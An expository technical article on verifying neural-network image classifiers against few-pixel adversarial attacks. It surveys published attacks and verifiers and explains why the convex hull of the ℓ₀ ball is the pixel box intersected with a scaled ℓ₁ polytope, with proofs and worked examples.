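# Verifying neural networks against few-pixel attacks: the convex hull of the ℓ₀ ball and linear bound propagation

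## Few-pixel attacks and what a robustness proof says

A few-pixel attack changes a few pixels in an image, each by any amount, so that an image classifier gives the wrong label. Verifying a neural network against such attacks means proving, for a particular image, that no such change exists. The work draws on machine learning and formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Few-pixel attacks pose a particular difficulty because the verification methods that scale best work with convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, and the images an attacker can produce by changing a few pixels do not form a convex set.

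### Images, scores and margins

A computer stores a grey image as one number per pixel, usually scaled from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Most experiments on few-pixel verification use three collections of small images, each with ten classes. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, both at 28 × 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers per image. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles at 32 × 32, or 1,024 pixels and 3,072 numbers per image. Papers on attacks also use ImageNet, whose photographs researchers commonly resize to 224 × 224, or 50,176 pixels.

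A classifier turns these numbers into one score per class and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines the basic kind of network as a stack of layers. Each layer takes a vector x and returns f(Ax + b), where A is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of biases and f is an activation function. In a ReLU network, the activation function is max(0, z). A neuron is active when its input is zero or more, and returns that input unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and returns zero. Three such neurons are enough to compute the larger of two numbers, since max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The network is hard to analyse because neurons can switch between active and inactive; as long as none does, the whole network is a linear function of the image.

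The margin of the original label y over another label j is the difference between their scores, f_y(x) − f_j(x). With ten classes there are nine margins, and the label stays y as long as all nine are positive. Suppose a network is given a picture of a seven and outputs a score of 6.1 for "7" and 4.8 for "1". The margin of "7" over "1" is 1.3, and an attacker who wants the answer "1" has to push it below zero.

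### Many faint changes or a few large ones

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Which alterations count as slight depends on how we measure them. For example, on an all-black image of MNIST's size, one attacker might brighten every pixel by 0.01, which is too little to see, while another might turn five pixels white.

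| Measure of the change | All 784 pixels by 0.01 | Five pixels by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, the largest single change | 0.01 | 1 |
| ℓ₂, the square root of the summed squares | 0.28 | 2.24 |
| ℓ₁, the sum of the changes | 7.84 | 5 |
| ℓ₀, the number of changed pixels | 784 | 5 |

A limit of 0.01 on the largest change allows the faint attack but not the five white pixels, while a limit of five on the number of changed pixels does the reverse. So a guarantee for one measure can give no protection under the other. The five white pixels are plainly visible, but a person still sees a seven with some specks on it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *Sparse-RS* (2020) that changes of this sort do not alter what the picture shows.

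The pixel budget t is the largest number of pixels the attacker may change, and the allowed box D is the set of all images whose values stay within their permitted ranges. The ℓ₀ ball around an image is the set of all images in D that differ from it in at most t pixels. In a colour image, a changed pixel counts once, however many of its channels change. Some attack papers count channel values instead, and Croce and colleagues warn against comparing the two counts directly. Fifteen changed values can lie in anywhere from five to fifteen pixels.

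### How attackers find the pixels

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, studied the extreme case, t = 1. Their attack needs only the classifier's output probabilities. In the main experiments it keeps 400 candidates, each made of two coordinates and three colour values, and improves them by differential evolution. It combines old candidates into new ones and keeps whichever of each parent and child fools the network better. On three networks, changing one pixel fooled the network on 22.6%, 31.4% and 35.2% of the images from the original CIFAR-10 test set that it had labelled correctly. The paper's better-known figures, 63.5% to 72.9%, come from a Kaggle version of the test set that contains blurred, rotated and noisy images, and they include images that the networks had misclassified before the attack.

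Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* and found that differential evolution still dominates one-pixel attacks. Other searches are available for larger pixel budgets, including Sparse-RS, which also needs only the classifier's scores. It starts from t random pixels, sets each of their channels to 0 or 1 at random, and then repeatedly swaps some of them for other pixels with new random colours. It keeps a swap only if the loss, normally the margin, goes down, and it swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on. With 50 pixels, about 0.1% of an ImageNet picture, and at most 10,000 queries per image, it raised the error rates of two standard networks to 98.2% and 95.8%.

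Other attacks follow the network's gradient, the direction in which small changes to the image lower the margin fastest. The number of changed values has no gradient to follow because it changes in whole steps. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) therefore replaces this count with a smooth sum of terms δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), where δᵢ is the change to value i and σ is a small constant. A term is 0 for an unchanged value and close to 1 for a clearly changed one. After each step, the attack resets the smallest changes to zero. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist small changes spread over the whole image, σ-zero succeeded on 76.5% of the test images while changing at most 24 of 3,072 values. These are channel values, so the number of changed pixels could be smaller.

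The newest measurements, which count changed pixels, come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026). It reports results on 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images for an ensemble of attacks, counting an image as broken if any attack succeeds. A standard network stayed correct on 5.7% of the images when the attacks could change five pixels, and on 0.1% when they could change ten. Training against ℓ∞ changes gave limited protection, with five networks trained this way staying correct on between 5.2% and 8.9% of their images at 20 pixels. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, a verifier could therefore prove ten-pixel robustness on very few images.

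### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A successful attack produces an image that anyone can check by running it through the network. When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example, or the search may have missed it. The same 2026 experiments give an idea of how often searches miss. The table shows the percentage of images still correctly classified after each attack, on a standard network and on one trained against a gradient attack called Sparse-PGD. GreedyPixel chooses pixels in an order fixed at the start. GRS, the attack the paper proposes, is a random search guided by the gradient.

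| Attack | Standard network, t = 5 | Trained against Sparse-PGD, t = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | 61.1% | 73.5% |
| σ-zero | 26.7% | 78.4% |
| Sparse-PGD (projected variant) | 8.7% | 75.4% |
| Sparse-RS | 6.8% | 35.2% |
| Ensemble (two Sparse-PGD variants and Sparse-RS) | 5.7% | 35.2% |
| Ensemble and GRS together | 5.0% | 31.9% |

Running only σ-zero would suggest that the standard network survives five-pixel attacks on more than a quarter of the images. The true figure is at most 5.0%, and a better attack may lower that bound. The right-hand column is more troubling, because that network has learned to resist the attack that looks natural for the test. Sparse-PGD follows the gradient and accepts every step, but on this network the gradient ranks the pixels wrongly. Sparse-RS checks the actual loss after each exchange, and it breaks more than half of the images that Sparse-PGD leaves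 standing. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) reports a similar earlier case, in which networks trained against an older attack, PGD₀, held up poorly against stronger sparse attacks. Cinà and colleagues warn that weak attacks create this kind of false sense of security.

A network's weak point may also be a single pixel. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) looked for single pixels whose change alters the label a network gives an MNIST digit. Out of 784 pixels per image, it found 47 in a picture of a seven and one in a picture of a two. Some pairs of pixels changed the label although neither pixel did so alone, so testing pixels one at a time can miss attacks. Testing every combination is infeasible even for five pixels. There are about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose five pixels from an MNIST image, and with 256 grey levels each choice allows about 10¹² new settings in which all five change.

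### What a proof guarantees

A proof has to cover all of those images at once, and it needs an exact statement to prove. Nobody can write down in mathematics what makes a picture a picture of a dog; as Bollig remarks, if we could, we would probably not need the network. That small changes leave the label alone is a statement one can write down. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, give the form that applies here. A classifier is locally robust at an image for budget t if it assigns every image in the ℓ₀ ball the same label as the original. In terms of margins, with x̄ for the original image and B for the ball around it, the condition is

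min over labels j ≠ y, min over x in B, of f_y(x) − f_j(x) > 0.

A local robustness guarantee holds only for one network, one image and one pixel budget. It does not cover other images or an attacker who can change one more pixel. It guarantees that the network's original label will not change, but that label may be wrong, so researchers usually verify only images that the network classifies correctly.

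A verifier is a program that tries to decide whether this condition holds. It either proves robustness, produces a counterexample (an image in the ball with a different label), or returns "unknown". A verifier is sound if every network it declares robust at an image really is robust there. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every case. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete because they compute a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest margin instead of the smallest margin itself. If the smallest margin is 0.3, a bound of 0.1 proves robustness, but a bound of −0.2 does not, so the verifier returns "unknown" even though the network is robust.

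Attacks therefore give a lower bound on how many images have adversarial examples, and proofs give an upper bound. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026), a complete verifier for few-pixel attacks, runs an attack first to save effort. One of the paper's MNIST networks labelled 99 of 100 test images correctly. The σ-zero attack found adversarial examples within three pixels for 8 of the 99, within four for 17, within five for 31 and within six for 40. That leaves 68 images at five pixels, each of which either can be proved robust or has an adversarial example that σ-zero missed.

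### Why exact answers are expensive

*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verifier, argued that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and no known algorithm solves all their cases in time polynomial in the size of the input. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) found gaps in the argument and repaired them. The problem is to decide whether some permitted input leads to a specified output, as in a search for an adversarial example. To show that the problem is in NP, the original argument guessed an input and ran the network on it, but did not show that the numbers in a suitable input could be short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which neurons are active. Once that pattern is fixed, the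 network is linear, and linear programming can find a suitable input for the pattern, or show that there is none, in polynomial time. The problem is still hard because there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns for n neurons. It remains NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, although this describes the worst case and particular networks can be much easier.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) finds the minimum of a linear function under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU network, each neuron gets a 0-or-1 variable that indicates whether the neuron is active. A solver searches the combinations of these values, discarding whole groups that cannot contain a counterexample, until it finds a counterexample or has ruled out every combination.

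Sälzer and Lange spell out the encoding. For a neuron with input a and output y, the constraints are

a = y − s, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ M⁺(1 − z), s ≤ M⁻z,

where z is the 0-or-1 variable, s is an auxiliary variable, and M⁺ and M⁻ are constants such that a always lies between −M⁻ and M⁺. If z = 0, then s must be 0 and the output equals the input. If z = 1, the output must be 0. The encoding needs the two constants before the search can begin, so even the exact method depends on some prior estimate of how far each neuron's input can range.

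MILP makes a verifier complete in principle, provided the solver is sound and complete, a condition that Deng and colleagues state in their theorems. In practice, even a complete verifier has to answer "unknown" if it runs out of time. Deng and colleagues stopped most runs after 30 minutes, whereas an earlier verifier had allowed five hours per image. Their program therefore first tries bounds on the margins that are quick to compute, and calls the MILP solver only for small cases that the bounds do not settle.

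## Why the set of few-pixel changes is not convex

The quick bounds that a verifier tries first are easiest to compute over a convex set of images, and the ℓ₀ ball is not convex. For a grey image x̄ with n pixels and a pixel budget t, the ball is

B = { x in D : xᵢ ≠ x̄ᵢ for at most t of the n pixels }.

The box D is [0,1]⁷⁸⁴ for MNIST and [0,1]³⁰⁷² for CIFAR-10. In a colour image each xᵢ is a vector of three numbers, so an attacker who can change up to t pixels can change up to 3t numbers.

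### Counting pixels or counting values

To count channel values instead of pixels, Croce and colleagues treat each channel value as a separate pixel and run the greyscale version of their search on the resulting image, which has three times as many pixels.

Any t changed values lie in at most t pixels, so a proof of robustness to five changed pixels also covers five changed values. But t changed pixels can contain up to 3t changed values, so a verifier that counts values has to prove robustness to 15 changed values to guarantee it for five pixels. That proof covers many more combinations than the guarantee needs. For example, there are about 1.8 × 10⁸ ways to choose three of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, but about 6.6 × 10²⁵ ways to choose nine of its 3,072 values.

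Whether the budget counts pixels or values also affects how vulnerable a network looks. Croce and colleagues ran their search with a budget of 24 on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. On the network trained against ℓ₂ changes, the error rate under attack was 85.7% when the budget counted pixels and 63.4% when it counted values. On the one trained against ℓ₁ changes, the rates were 81.0% and 38.3%.

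Among the attacks, *Sparse-PGD* counts changed pixels, on the grounds that this is the more meaningful measure for images. The σ-zero attack of Cinà and colleagues counts changed values, and Sparse-RS can count either. Among the verifiers, FocusBranch and its predecessor CoVerD count pixels, and auto_LiRPA, a program for linear bound propagation, counts values. Combining these tools therefore takes some care. Deng and colleagues run σ-zero before verifying their other networks, but for their CIFAR-10 network they relied on examples from earlier work instead. An adversarial example from σ-zero would still have been valid there, but the attack minimises the number of changed values, so it may return three changed values in three pixels rather than six in two pixels.

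### Two pixels are enough

If a black image has only two pixels, (0, 0), an attacker who may change one of them can produce (a, 0) or (0, b) for any a and b between 0 and 1. In the plane, these images form an L, the bottom and left edges of a square. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) belong to the ball, but every point strictly between them, such as the midpoint (½, ½), changes both pixels and so lies outside it.

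The same argument works for larger images whenever t is at least 1 and smaller than the number of pixels. If one image changes pixels 1 to t and another changes only pixel t + 1, any mixture of the two changes t + 1 pixels, which is one more than allowed. A limit on the size of the changes, by contrast, still holds after averaging. If two images each stay within 0.01 of the original at every pixel, so does their average.

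The ball contains the straight line from the original image to any of its members, because shrinking a change never increases the number of changed pixels. An attacker who has used the whole budget and wants to exchange one pixel for another in small steps must therefore undo the first change before making the second, and undoing it may raise the margin again. This helps explain why gradient-based attacks struggle with few-pixel changes. PGD₀, for example, takes a gradient step and then moves the result back into the ball. *Sparse-PGD* reports that PGD₀ is very likely to get stuck at a point that no small step improves. Sparse-RS avoids the problem by swapping whole pixels.

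### A union of flat pieces

A verifier has to account for every image in the ball, so it cannot jump from place to place in this way, but it can divide the ball into convex pieces. For any set S of t pixels, the allowed images that agree with the original outside S form a box in which t values are free (3t in colour) and the others are constant. The ℓ₀ ball is the union of these boxes over all choices of S.

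Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen draw the case of three pixels and t = 2. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1 and the original is (0, 0, 0), so D is a cube with the original at its centre. Each of the three ways to choose two pixels gives a square through the centre. The squares cross at right angles and divide the cube into eight smaller cubes. Every image the attacker can produce lies on one of the squares, so none lies inside a smaller cube. The images (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are both in the ball, but their midpoint (½, ½, ½) is not, because it is at the centre of one of the smaller cubes. If the original is elsewhere in the cube, the squares move with it. For a black image with values from 0 to 1, they are the three faces that meet at the black corner.

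A classifier is robust on the whole ball exactly when it is robust on every piece, and each piece is a box, the shape that most verifiers accept. A simple procedure is therefore to check the pieces one by one. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) did roughly this in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. They searched each piece on a grid of pixel values and used a limit on how fast the network's output can change to control what the grid might miss. For 20 MNIST images and one changed pixel, this meant 15,680 separate searches, which they ran in parallel on graphics processors. The computation grows quickly with the number of pixels allowed to change, t, because the number of pieces grows roughly as nᵗ and the number of grid points in each piece grows exponentially with t.

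The table gives the number of pieces for an MNIST image. The times are illustrative, assuming a verifier can check 1,000 pieces per second.

| Pixel budget t | Sets of t pixels out of 784 | Time at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | under 1 second |
| 2 | 306,936 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 8.0 × 10⁷ | 22 hours |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 6 months |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10¹² | 77 years |
| 6 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 10,000 years |

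Going from t to t + 1 multiplies the count by (784 − t)/(t + 1), which is 156 for the step from four pixels to five. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), who introduced CoVerD in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, consider checking every piece infeasible in practice beyond t = 2. The count also grows with image size, and a 224 × 224 ImageNet image has about 1.3 billion pairs of pixels.

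A verifier must cover every piece, because an adversarial example in any one of them means the classifier is not robust. It can cover many pieces with a single check by letting a larger set of pixels vary at once, which is how CoVerD avoids checking each piece separately.

### Why patches are easier to list

In a patch attack, the changed pixels must lie together in a small region, usually a square. The attacker chooses where the region goes and what it contains. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) regard this as the more practical threat in the physical world, where an attacker would put a sticker or paint on an object.

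The set of images with a patch somewhere is not convex either. If one image has a patch in the top left corner and another has one in the bottom right, their average has changes in both corners. But an s × s patch fits into an m × m image in only (m − s + 1)² positions. A 2 × 2 patch on an MNIST image has 27² = 729 possible positions, while there are 1.6 × 10¹⁰ ways to choose any four pixels.

Chiang and colleagues could therefore check every position. For each one, they let the pixels inside the square range from 0 to 1, held the others fixed, and computed a lower bound on every margin. The smallest bound over all positions holds for the whole attack, including patches of any other shape that fits inside the square. The amount of computation grows with the number of pixels in the image. They found it acceptable for checking a finished network but too great to repeat throughout training,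 so during training they checked only a few positions, chosen either at random or by a second network that picked out dangerous ones.

A guarantee against small patches does not cover changes to a few scattered pixels, because two pixels in opposite corners of the image do not fit into any small square. A guarantee against few-pixel changes does cover patches with no more than that many pixels, so a network that is robust to any four changed pixels is also robust to every 2 × 2 patch.

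### Two convex enclosures that fail

A verifier can enclose the ball in a convex set, instead of splitting it, and try to prove robustness on that larger set. This is sound because the larger set contains every image in the ball. But it also contains images that the attacker cannot produce, and the proof fails if the classifier mislabels any of them.

Some of these extra images are unavoidable. Consider all the images made by turning exactly five pixels of a black MNIST image white. Each pixel is white in 5 out of every 784 of these images, so their average is almost black, with every pixel at about 0.006. A convex set that contains all the five-pixel images must also contain this average, even though the average differs from the black image in all 784 pixels. A good enclosure for verification therefore adds as little as possible beyond such averages.

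Many verifiers are built for boxes, so the natural first choice is to replace the ball with its bounding box, the smallest box that contains it. Even with a budget of one, the attacker can choose any pixel and give it any permitted value, so every pixel has its full range and the bounding box is the whole of D. In the two-pixel example, the box around the L is the full square, including (1, 1), where both pixels are white. The box is the same for every budget of at least one pixel, so it does not reflect the limit on the attacker. For MNIST, D contains every possible digit, and a classifier that gave all of them the same label would be useless. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen make this point about GPUPoly, the box verifier that CoVerD relies on. However precise its calculations, GPUPoly cannot prove robustness over the whole ball, because it would have to prove that every image in D gets the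 same label.

The ℓ₁ ball of radius t keeps some of the information about the budget. It contains every input whose changes add up to at most t in absolute value. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a changed pixel moves by at most 1, so t changed pixels move by at most t in total and the ℓ₀ ball fits inside. (For colour images the radius has to be 3t, since each of a pixel's three values can move by 1.)

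Of the familiar convex balls, the ℓ₁ ball comes closest to the set of few-pixel changes. An ℓ∞ ball needs radius 1 to contain all images with five fully changed pixels, an ℓ₂ ball needs radius √5 and an ℓ₁ ball needs radius 5. On a black MNIST image, the ℓ∞ ball lets the attacker brighten all 784 pixels by 1, the ℓ₂ ball by 0.08 and the ℓ₁ ball by 0.006. An ℓ₁ limit still does not force the changes to be sparse, and *Sparse-PGD* cites experiments in which an attack under such a limit fooled networks with non-sparse changes.

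The larger problem is that the ℓ₁ ball extends far beyond D. Its corners are the inputs in which a single pixel changes by the whole budget t. On a black image with t = 5, that pixel has the value 5 or −5, while the permitted range is 0 to 1. No attacker can submit such an image, but the network still computes scores for it. A verifier that uses the ℓ₁ ball must prove that the label stays the same for these images too, and may fail only because of them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen show that rescaling each pixel's changes to fit its range, and then cutting the corners off at the edge of D, leaves exactly the smallest convex set that contains the ℓ₀ ball.

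## The convex hull of the ℓ₀ ball

The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, and it consists of all weighted averages of the set's points. Since the ℓ₀ ball can have trillions of flat pieces, one might expect its hull to be hopelessly complicated. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that, apart from the limits on each pixel's value, a single condition describes it:

conv(B) = D ∩ P.

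Here D is the allowed box and P is the scaled ℓ₁ polytope. P contains every input whose pixel changes add up to at most t, with each change measured as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction.

### Measuring a change against the room it has

Suppose pixel i can take values from aᵢ to bᵢ, its original value is x̄ᵢ and its new value is yᵢ. Its scaled distance uᵢ(y) is

- (yᵢ − x̄ᵢ) / (bᵢ − x̄ᵢ) if the value has gone up,
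- (x̄ᵢ − yᵢ) / (x̄ᵢ − aᵢ) if the value has gone down,
- 0 if the value is the same.

The distance is 1 when the pixel reaches either end of its range. The polytope P is the set of all inputs y with u₁(y) + … + uₙ(y) ≤ t.

If a pixel can range from −1 to 1 and changes from 0 to 0.3, it moves up by 0.3 out of a possible 1, so its scaled distance is 0.3. If it changes from 0.7 to 0.3, it moves down by 0.4 out of a possible 1.7, so its scaled distance is 0.4/1.7 ≈ 0.235. The second change is larger but uses less of the budget because the pixel had more room to move in that direction. The pixel has only 0.3 of room above 0.7, so a move from 0.7 to 0.85 has a scaled distance of 0.5. When there is no room, as when a black pixel would have to go below 0, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen set the distance to infinity, which keeps such inputs out of P.

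On a black MNIST image, each pixel's scaled distance is its new value, so the hull contains all images in D whose pixel values add up to at most t. The average of all the images with five white pixels is almost black, and its values add up to 5, so it is on the boundary of the hull for t = 5. Brightening every pixel of the black image by 0.01 gives a sum of 7.84, so the result is outside the hull for t = 5 but inside it for t = 8. A proof that covers the whole hull for t = 8 would therefore cover this faint change to all 784 pixels, which an eight-pixel attacker cannot make.

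The scaling makes no difference on a black image because every pixel can change by up to 1. On a uniformly mid-grey image, each pixel can change by only 0.5 in either direction. The ordinary ℓ₁ ball of radius 5, even when intersected with D, then allows ten pixels to reach black or white, while the scaled polytope allows only five.

Suppose an image has two pixels with values from 0 to 1, the original is (0.25, 0.5), and t = 1. The ball is a cross whose arms run through the original to the edges of the square, and the hull is the kite that joins the four ends of the arms. The image (0.5, 0.75) has scaled distances of 1/3 and 1/2, which add up to 5/6, so it is inside the kite. The image (0.1, 0.75) has scaled distances of 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 1.1, so it is just outside.

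With three pixels and t = 2, the hull is a cube with some of its corners cut off. If the original is at the centre of the cube, reaching any of the eight corners takes three changes, so the hull excludes them all. The hull then has twelve corners of its own, each with two pixels at an end of their range and the third at its original value. If the original is black, only the all-white corner takes three changes to reach, so the hull is the cube with that corner cut off. For an original elsewhere inside the cube, such as (−0.3, 0, 0.65) with values from −1 to 1, the hull again excludes all eight corners, but the cuts are at different angles than when the original is at the centre.

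In higher dimensions, there are far too many corners to list. If every pixel of an MNIST image is strictly between black and white, its five-pixel hull has about 7.8 × 10¹³ corners, one for each way to choose five pixels and set each to black or white. But to test whether an image is in the hull, a program only has to check that its 784 values are in range and add up 784 scaled distances.

The theorem also holds if the attacker can change only pixels from a chosen set. The other pixels are then constants, and the sum includes only the chosen ones. Verifiers that split the image into blocks of pixels need this version.

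### Why the hull is exactly this set

The set D ∩ P contains the hull because it is convex and contains the ball. An image in the ball lies in D and has at most t changed pixels. Each changed pixel has a scaled distance of at most 1, so the distances add up to at most t and the image also lies in P. The box D is convex. The graph of uᵢ against the pixel's value is a V with its tip at the original value, possibly steeper on one side than on the other, so uᵢ is a convex function. The sum of the uᵢ is then convex too, so if it is at most t at two inputs, it is at most t everywhere on the line segment between them. P is therefore convex, and so is D ∩ P.

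Showing that D ∩ P contains nothing outside the hull is harder. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen use the Krein–Milman theorem, which implies that a closed, bounded, convex set is the hull of its extreme points. An extreme point is one that is not the midpoint of two other points in the set, such as a corner of a polygon. So if every extreme point of D ∩ P belongs to the ℓ₀ ball, D ∩ P lies within the ball's hull.

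Suppose an image y in D ∩ P has a pixel that has changed only part of the way, with a scaled distance strictly between 0 and 1. There are two cases.

- If the distances add up to less than t, there is some budget left. Move the pixel a little further from its original value to get one image, and a little closer by the same amount to get another. Both are still in D ∩ P and y is their midpoint, so y is not an extreme point.
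- If the distances add up to exactly t, moving the pixel further would break the budget. But t is a whole number, and every distance lies between 0 and 1, so at least one other pixel must also have changed only part of the way. Move the first pixel further and the second one back by the same scaled amount, then do the reverse. The total stays at t both times, and y is again a midpoint.

Therefore, at an extreme point, every pixel either has its original value or is at an end of its range, so every distance is 0 or 1. Since the distances add up to at most t, at most t pixels have changed, and the image is in the ball.

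For example, take three black pixels, t = 2 and the image (1, 0.6, 0.4). The budget is used up, and the second and third pixels are both fractional. Trading 0.4 between them in each direction gives (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0.2, 0.8), whose midpoint is the original image. The first is already in the ball. The second is a mixture of 20% of (1, 1, 0) and 80% of (1, 0, 1), so the original image is a mixture of 60% of (1, 1, 0) and 40% of (1, 0, 1), both of which a two-pixel attacker can produce.

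### Why t has to be a whole number

The second case of the proof would fail for a fractional budget. With two black pixels and t = 1.5, the image (1, 0.5) uses the whole budget, but only its second pixel is fractional, so there is no other fractional pixel to offset a change to it. The image is therefore a corner of D ∩ P even though it has two changed pixels. An attacker with a budget of 1.5 can still change only one pixel, so the true hull is the triangle in which the two values sum to at most 1, and D ∩ P is too large. Rounding the budget down to a whole number fixes this and excludes no attacks, because the number of changed pixels is always whole.

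Fractional budgets do have a use in robust optimisation, a branch of operations research that looks for plans that still work when the data differ somewhat from what was expected. The budget limits how many uncertain quantities can deviate from their expected values at once. Dai and Ho (2026), in *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?*, study when a data-driven planning method approaches the best possible plan as the data grow. One of their conditions for this holds automatically if the set of possible data is simple, meaning that the number of edges at every corner equals the set's dimension. They show that every fractional budget makes the set simple when the quantities can deviate in only one direction, like the pixels of a black image.

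Whole-number budgets generally do not make the hull simple. In the hull around a black MNIST image with t = 5, some corners have five white pixels. Each edge from such a corner either turns one of the five black again or swaps it for one of the other 779 pixels. That makes 3,900 edges, whereas a corner of a simple polytope in 784 dimensions has only 784. This does no harm in verification, which relies on the corners being images an attacker can make. Dai and Ho find that a fractional budget does not always make the set simple either when the quantities can deviate in both directions, as grey pixels can.

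### Switching pixels on and off

There is a second way to arrive at the same hull, which starts from the encoding that a MILP solver would use. Give each pixel a variable zᵢ that is 1 if the attacker can change the pixel and 0 if not. The ℓ₀ ball is then the set of images y for which some choice of z satisfies

x̄ᵢ − (x̄ᵢ − aᵢ)zᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ x̄ᵢ + (bᵢ − x̄ᵢ)zᵢ for every pixel i,

z₁ + … + zₙ ≤ t, with every zᵢ either 0 or 1.

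If zᵢ = 0, both limits equal x̄ᵢ, so the pixel cannot change. If zᵢ = 1, the limits are aᵢ and bᵢ, so the pixel can take any value in its range.

Now let each zᵢ take any value between 0 and 1. A pixel with zᵢ = 0.5 can go halfway to either end of its range. For a given image y, the smallest zᵢ that allows the value yᵢ is the scaled distance uᵢ(y). A suitable z therefore exists if and only if every scaled distance is at most 1 (y is in D) and the distances add up to at most t (y is in P). So the relaxed constraints describe D ∩ P.

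This also explains why every image in D ∩ P is an average of few-pixel images. When t is a whole number, the trading argument applies to z itself, so any fractional z within the budget is a weighted average of on/off patterns with at most t ones. For example, the image (0.5, 0.75) from the kite, where the original is (0.25, 0.5), has scaled distances z = (1/3, 1/2). This z is the average of the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) with weights 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Turning the "on" pixels in each pattern fully white and leaving the others unchanged gives the images (1, 0.5), (0.25, 1) and (0.25, 0.5). Their average with the same weights is (0.5, 0.75).

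The variable zᵢ is thus the share of the averaged images in which pixel i changes. Each image changes at most t pixels, so the shares add up to at most t. A pixel that changes in a third of the images can move, on average, by at most a third of the largest change allowed in a single image.

A MILP solver normally starts by letting all its 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, because the resulting linear programme is quick to solve and gives a lower bound. Such relaxations are often loose, and the solver has to tighten them by branching or adding constraints. Here the relaxed input constraints describe the hull of the ball, which is the smallest convex set containing it, so they cannot be tightened. For MNIST, they require 784 extra variables and 2,353 linear inequalities, three for each pixel (including zᵢ ≤ 1) and one for the budget. If the network were a linear function, the solver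 would find the exact smallest margin without branching. For a real network, relaxing the neurons' 0-or-1 variables loosens the bound. The solver also eventually has to require each zᵢ to be 0 or 1 again, since a point in the hull that changes the label may not be an image the attacker can make.

The encoding is this tight only if its constraints use how far each pixel can move up or down. For pixel values from 0 to 1, the constraints |yᵢ − x̄ᵢ| ≤ zᵢ and 0 ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 are also correct, because they allow the same images when every zᵢ is 0 or 1. But when z can be fractional, they give the ordinary ℓ₁ ball intersected with D. On a mid-grey image, twice as many pixels as the budget permits can then change all the way to 0 or 1.

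### Colour images

For a colour image, one switch per pixel is still enough, with the same zᵢ limiting red, green and blue. The smallest zᵢ that allows the new colour is the largest of the three scaled distances, so only that one counts. Writing uᵢⱼ for the scaled distance of channel j in pixel i, the condition becomes

max(u₁₁, u₁₂, u₁₃) + … + max(uₙ₁, uₙ₂, uₙ₃) ≤ t.

Suppose a pixel changes from (0.2, 0.5, 1) to (0.6, 0.5, 0.7), with values from 0 to 1. Red rises by 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, green stays the same, and blue falls by 0.3 out of a possible 1. The scaled distances are 0.5, 0 and 0.3, and the pixel uses 0.5 of the budget because that is the largest of the three. Green and blue could each move as far as halfway from their original value to either end of the range without using more of the budget.

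Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove this version for any number of channels. The argument is the same except for the trade between two pixels, because moving only one channel may leave a pixel's largest distance unchanged or make another channel the largest. So they first show that at an extreme point all the changed channels of a pixel have the same scaled distance. If one channel's distance were smaller than the largest, that channel could move slightly in either direction without changing the largest distance, and the image would be the midpoint of two other points in the set. They can then move all the changed channels of a pixel together and trade between two pixels as before.

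If the budget counts channel values instead of pixels, the sum includes every uᵢⱼ, not just the largest one for each pixel. Changing a pixel from black to white then uses 3 units of the budget instead of 1. The hull for three values, which covers one changed pixel, also contains images in which three different pixels have each changed completely in one channel. Such an image is outside the hull for one pixel because it would use three times the budget.

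### Replacing words

Text classifiers face an attack with the same structure, in which the attacker can replace up to t words of a sentence with synonyms. The network receives each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Each word corresponds to a pixel, and the numbers in its embedding correspond to the pixel's colour channels. Unlike a pixel, which can take any value in its range, a word has only a short list of substitutes.

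Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, had to enclose this set for replaced words and mistyped characters. They rejected the bounding box because it contains inputs in which every word has changed at once, the same problem it has for images. If the attacker can make only one replacement, the possible inputs are the original sentence and M altered ones. Their hull, which the paper calls a simplex, has at most M + 1 corners. The number of sentences grows exponentially with the number of replacements allowed, and they considered the hull infeasible to work with for more than one. Instead, they stretched the one-replacement simplex away from the original sentence by a factor of t, so that it contains every sentence with up to t replacements and has no more corners than before.

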